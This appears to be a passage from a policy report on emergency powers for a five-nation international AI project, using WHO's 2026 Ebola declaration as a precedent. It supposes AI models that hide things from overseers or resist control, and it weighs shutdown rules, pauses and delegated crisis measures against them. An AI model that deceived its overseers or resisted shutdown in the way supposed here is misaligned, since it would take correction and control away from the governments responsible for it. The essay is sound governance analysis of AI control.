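On 15 May 2026 a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola, WHO reports. Early on 17 May the Director-General declared an emergency after consulting the health ministers of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. According to WHO (2026), no Director-General had ever declared an emergency before convening the Emergency Committee. The declaration, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), set out the legal basis and the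 evidence, and promised a committee meeting as soon as possible. The committee met on 19 May and agreed, and formal recommendations followed on 22 May (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026).

Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, can declare its own continental emergencies. In August 2024 it declared one for mpox a day before WHO did, according to *Dealing with mpox in southeast Asia*. WHO made its 2024 declaration on its committee's advice, according to *Public health round-up* (2024). *Lessons Learnt From the COVID-19 Pandemic* gives dates for two earlier outbreaks, which together with the mpox case show where delays occur.

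| Step | Time taken |
| --- | --- |
| SARS, from the first cases to the first report to WHO (2002–2003) | About 12 weeks |
| COVID-19, from WHO's declaration to a serious reaction in most countries (2020) | About six weeks |
| Mpox, from the first cases in four more African countries to Africa CDC's declaration (2024) | Two to six weeks |
| Ebola, from laboratory confirmation to WHO's declaration (2026) | Two days |
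| Ebola, from the declaration to the committee's meeting (2026) | Two days |

Acting before the committee met probably saved a couple of days, which matters in an epidemic, but the other delays were much longer. By the 2026 declaration there were already 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, because the virus had spread for some time before anyone detected it. An AI project could likewise give its director excellent emergency powers and still act late because its monitoring was poor or a host government withheld information.

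The Director-General also cannot make countries act, as the six-week lag in 2020 showed. In 2026, Uganda had no new cases after 16 July, but the epidemic in the Congo was still growing rapidly in late August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Fighting in the area and the lack of an approved vaccine would have made the epidemic hard to control under any rules. An AI project's director should be able to operate the switches and access controls directly, because a declaration alone would leave the five governments to decide what to do.

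WHO's Director-General could also release money at once, and approved $3.9 million from a contingency fund within days. The five states could set aside a similar reserve so that a budget dispute would not delay a repair.

### When stopping does harm

Switching off an AI system that is in use can endanger people, whereas stopping a training run rarely does. Suppose the project's approved model monitors the members' power grids for intruders and repairs the flaws that intruders exploit. While an attack is under way, member D wants to shut the model down because D suspects it is hiding something.

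Suppose shutting down the model would do 10 units of damage on the scale used earlier, where a disaster does 500. If only D sees a warning, the chance of danger is about 0.45 percent, so a shutdown that prevented the disaster would avoid an expected loss of about 2, and the members should keep the model running. If two members see a warning, the chance is 8.7 percent and the expected loss avoided is about 43, so they should shut it down. The rules could therefore let any one member stop training but require two to shut down a model that protects something essential.

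A broadly worded halt could also prevent a repair. Engineers often correct a finished model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further. Scher and colleagues count fine-tuning as a training run, so if a project used their definition and ordered all training to stop, nobody would be allowed to fix a faulty model that was still in use. The order should exempt repairs that the evaluators have approved.

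The best response to a hostile AI may sometimes be another AI. Gruetzemacher includes "countermeasure AI" among the first steps against a system that resists control. Forethought's series on international projects suggests that they restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, particularly the ability to do AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting. Forethought is unsure whether this is technically feasible. If it is, a halt could cover the research systems and leave defensive ones running. However, a model that can find weak points to repair can usually also find weak points to attack.

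At the extreme, Gruetzemacher considers shutting down power and production to stop a system that threatens human survival, which could kill many people. He argues that leaders will be more willing to order drastic measures if they have prepared for the consequences, for example by securing supplies of food and medicine. On a smaller scale, the five states could keep a simpler backup for every system they might have to switch off. A backup might reduce the damage from D's shutdown from 10 to 1, and a single warning would then be enough to justify the shutdown.

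### A month to deliberate

Some emergencies develop over weeks and raise questions that no director should settle. For these, Forethought proposes that the United States commit in advance to pausing frontier development for one month once AI is about to speed up technological progress dramatically. A panel of leading experts, guided by technical and economic benchmarks, would decide when to begin the pause. During the month, delegates would draft treaties on issues such as further AI development, new weapons and the protection of democracy. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

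This kind of pause has an advantage over D's halt, because no member has to accuse another and none can choose the date to suit itself. Its main purpose is to give governments time to think when they are most likely to use that time well, with better evidence than they have today and more capable AI to help them. If the panel declares too early that the threshold has been reached, the project loses a month.

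Forethought concedes that a month-long pause may be too long if the leader is only a few months ahead, and may come too late if progress takes off within days. It considers such a fast takeoff very unlikely, and suggests that the pause could start automatically at the threshold if states agreed to this beforehand. The convention could also continue beyond a month, but unless the members agree otherwise, work presumably restarts on schedule, so B could stall until the month ended. The five states could remove that incentive by letting any two members extend the pause once, by another month.

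### Powers the five states could delegate

Chatham House, a London policy institute, points out that organisations can activate their own crisis protocols without waiting for states to reach consensus. Before the first run, the five states could agree on their own crisis protocols, such as the following.

| Measure | Who orders it | Trigger | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop a training run | Any engineer, through the duty officer | Suspected imminent danger | One hour, or a day if an official of another nationality agrees. Then a member must call a halt. |
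| Isolate a system, restrict access to it or repair it | The duty officer | A breach of an agreed technical limit, or repeated incidents of the same kind | Three days, then until the evaluators find it safe, if the director confirms the order |
| Tighten a limit | The director | A written warning from the evaluators | Thirty days, then a month at a time if any two members want to keep it |
| Trace stolen weights and warn governments | The director, under a plan the members have approved | Evidence of a copy outside the project | Until the evaluators report that the search is complete |
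| Use approved models to defend a network | The director | A request from the member under attack | One week, renewable by four members |
| Switch off a model that protects infrastructure | The director and two members | Evidence that the model itself is dangerous | One week, renewable by two members |

The director should have to give written reasons for each decision within a day, and a panel of outside experts should review it within two days, as WHO's committee did. The panel would advise, and any four members could cancel a measure at any time.

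The agreement should also list what the director can never do, even in an emergency. The list would include raising a limit, approving a scaling step, publishing weights, attacking another state's computers and operating on a member's territory without its consent. The director may therefore be unable to reach stolen weights in a country that refuses to help.

Each state will also keep its own emergency powers. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). If A hosts the data centre, it could declare a national emergency and take control of the machines. The agreement should at least require A to let the other members' inspectors stay on site, though this requirement may be hard to enforce during an emergency.

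### Powers that outlast the emergency

The main objection to emergency powers is that officials rarely give them up when the emergency ends. *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014* records that WHO declared the spread of polio an emergency in May 2014. WHO was still extending that emergency more than ten years later. Polio had not gone away, so this may have been justified. But an AI project could find it much harder than WHO to tell when a danger is over, and a cautious director will always be able to name some remaining risk.

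Regular votes remove most unnecessary restrictions if members reassess the evidence each time. If any two members can keep a tighter limit for another month, then on the earlier figures a necessary limit survives three reviews 91 percent of the time and an unnecessary one about once in 1,800 cases. But two members that oppose larger models on principle could renew a limit forever. To prevent this, keeping a limit beyond six months could require a majority. At a single review, a majority rule would preserve a necessary limit 84 percent of the time and an unnecessary one about 1 percent of the time.

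The director could avoid these votes by declaring a new emergency whenever the old one ended. The agreement should therefore require new evidence for a repeated order and let any four members dismiss the director. Under the MIRI draft, dismissal apparently requires consensus, so one loyal government could keep a Director-General in office until the four-year term ends.

Because the director could only restrict the work, an emergency that lasted too long would usually delay the project without making the models more dangerous. But if the director limited a powerful model to a few users for security reasons, and those users were all in A's ministries, A would have an advantage over its partners until the emergency ended. Any restriction on access should apply equally to all five governments, with the evaluators as the only exception.
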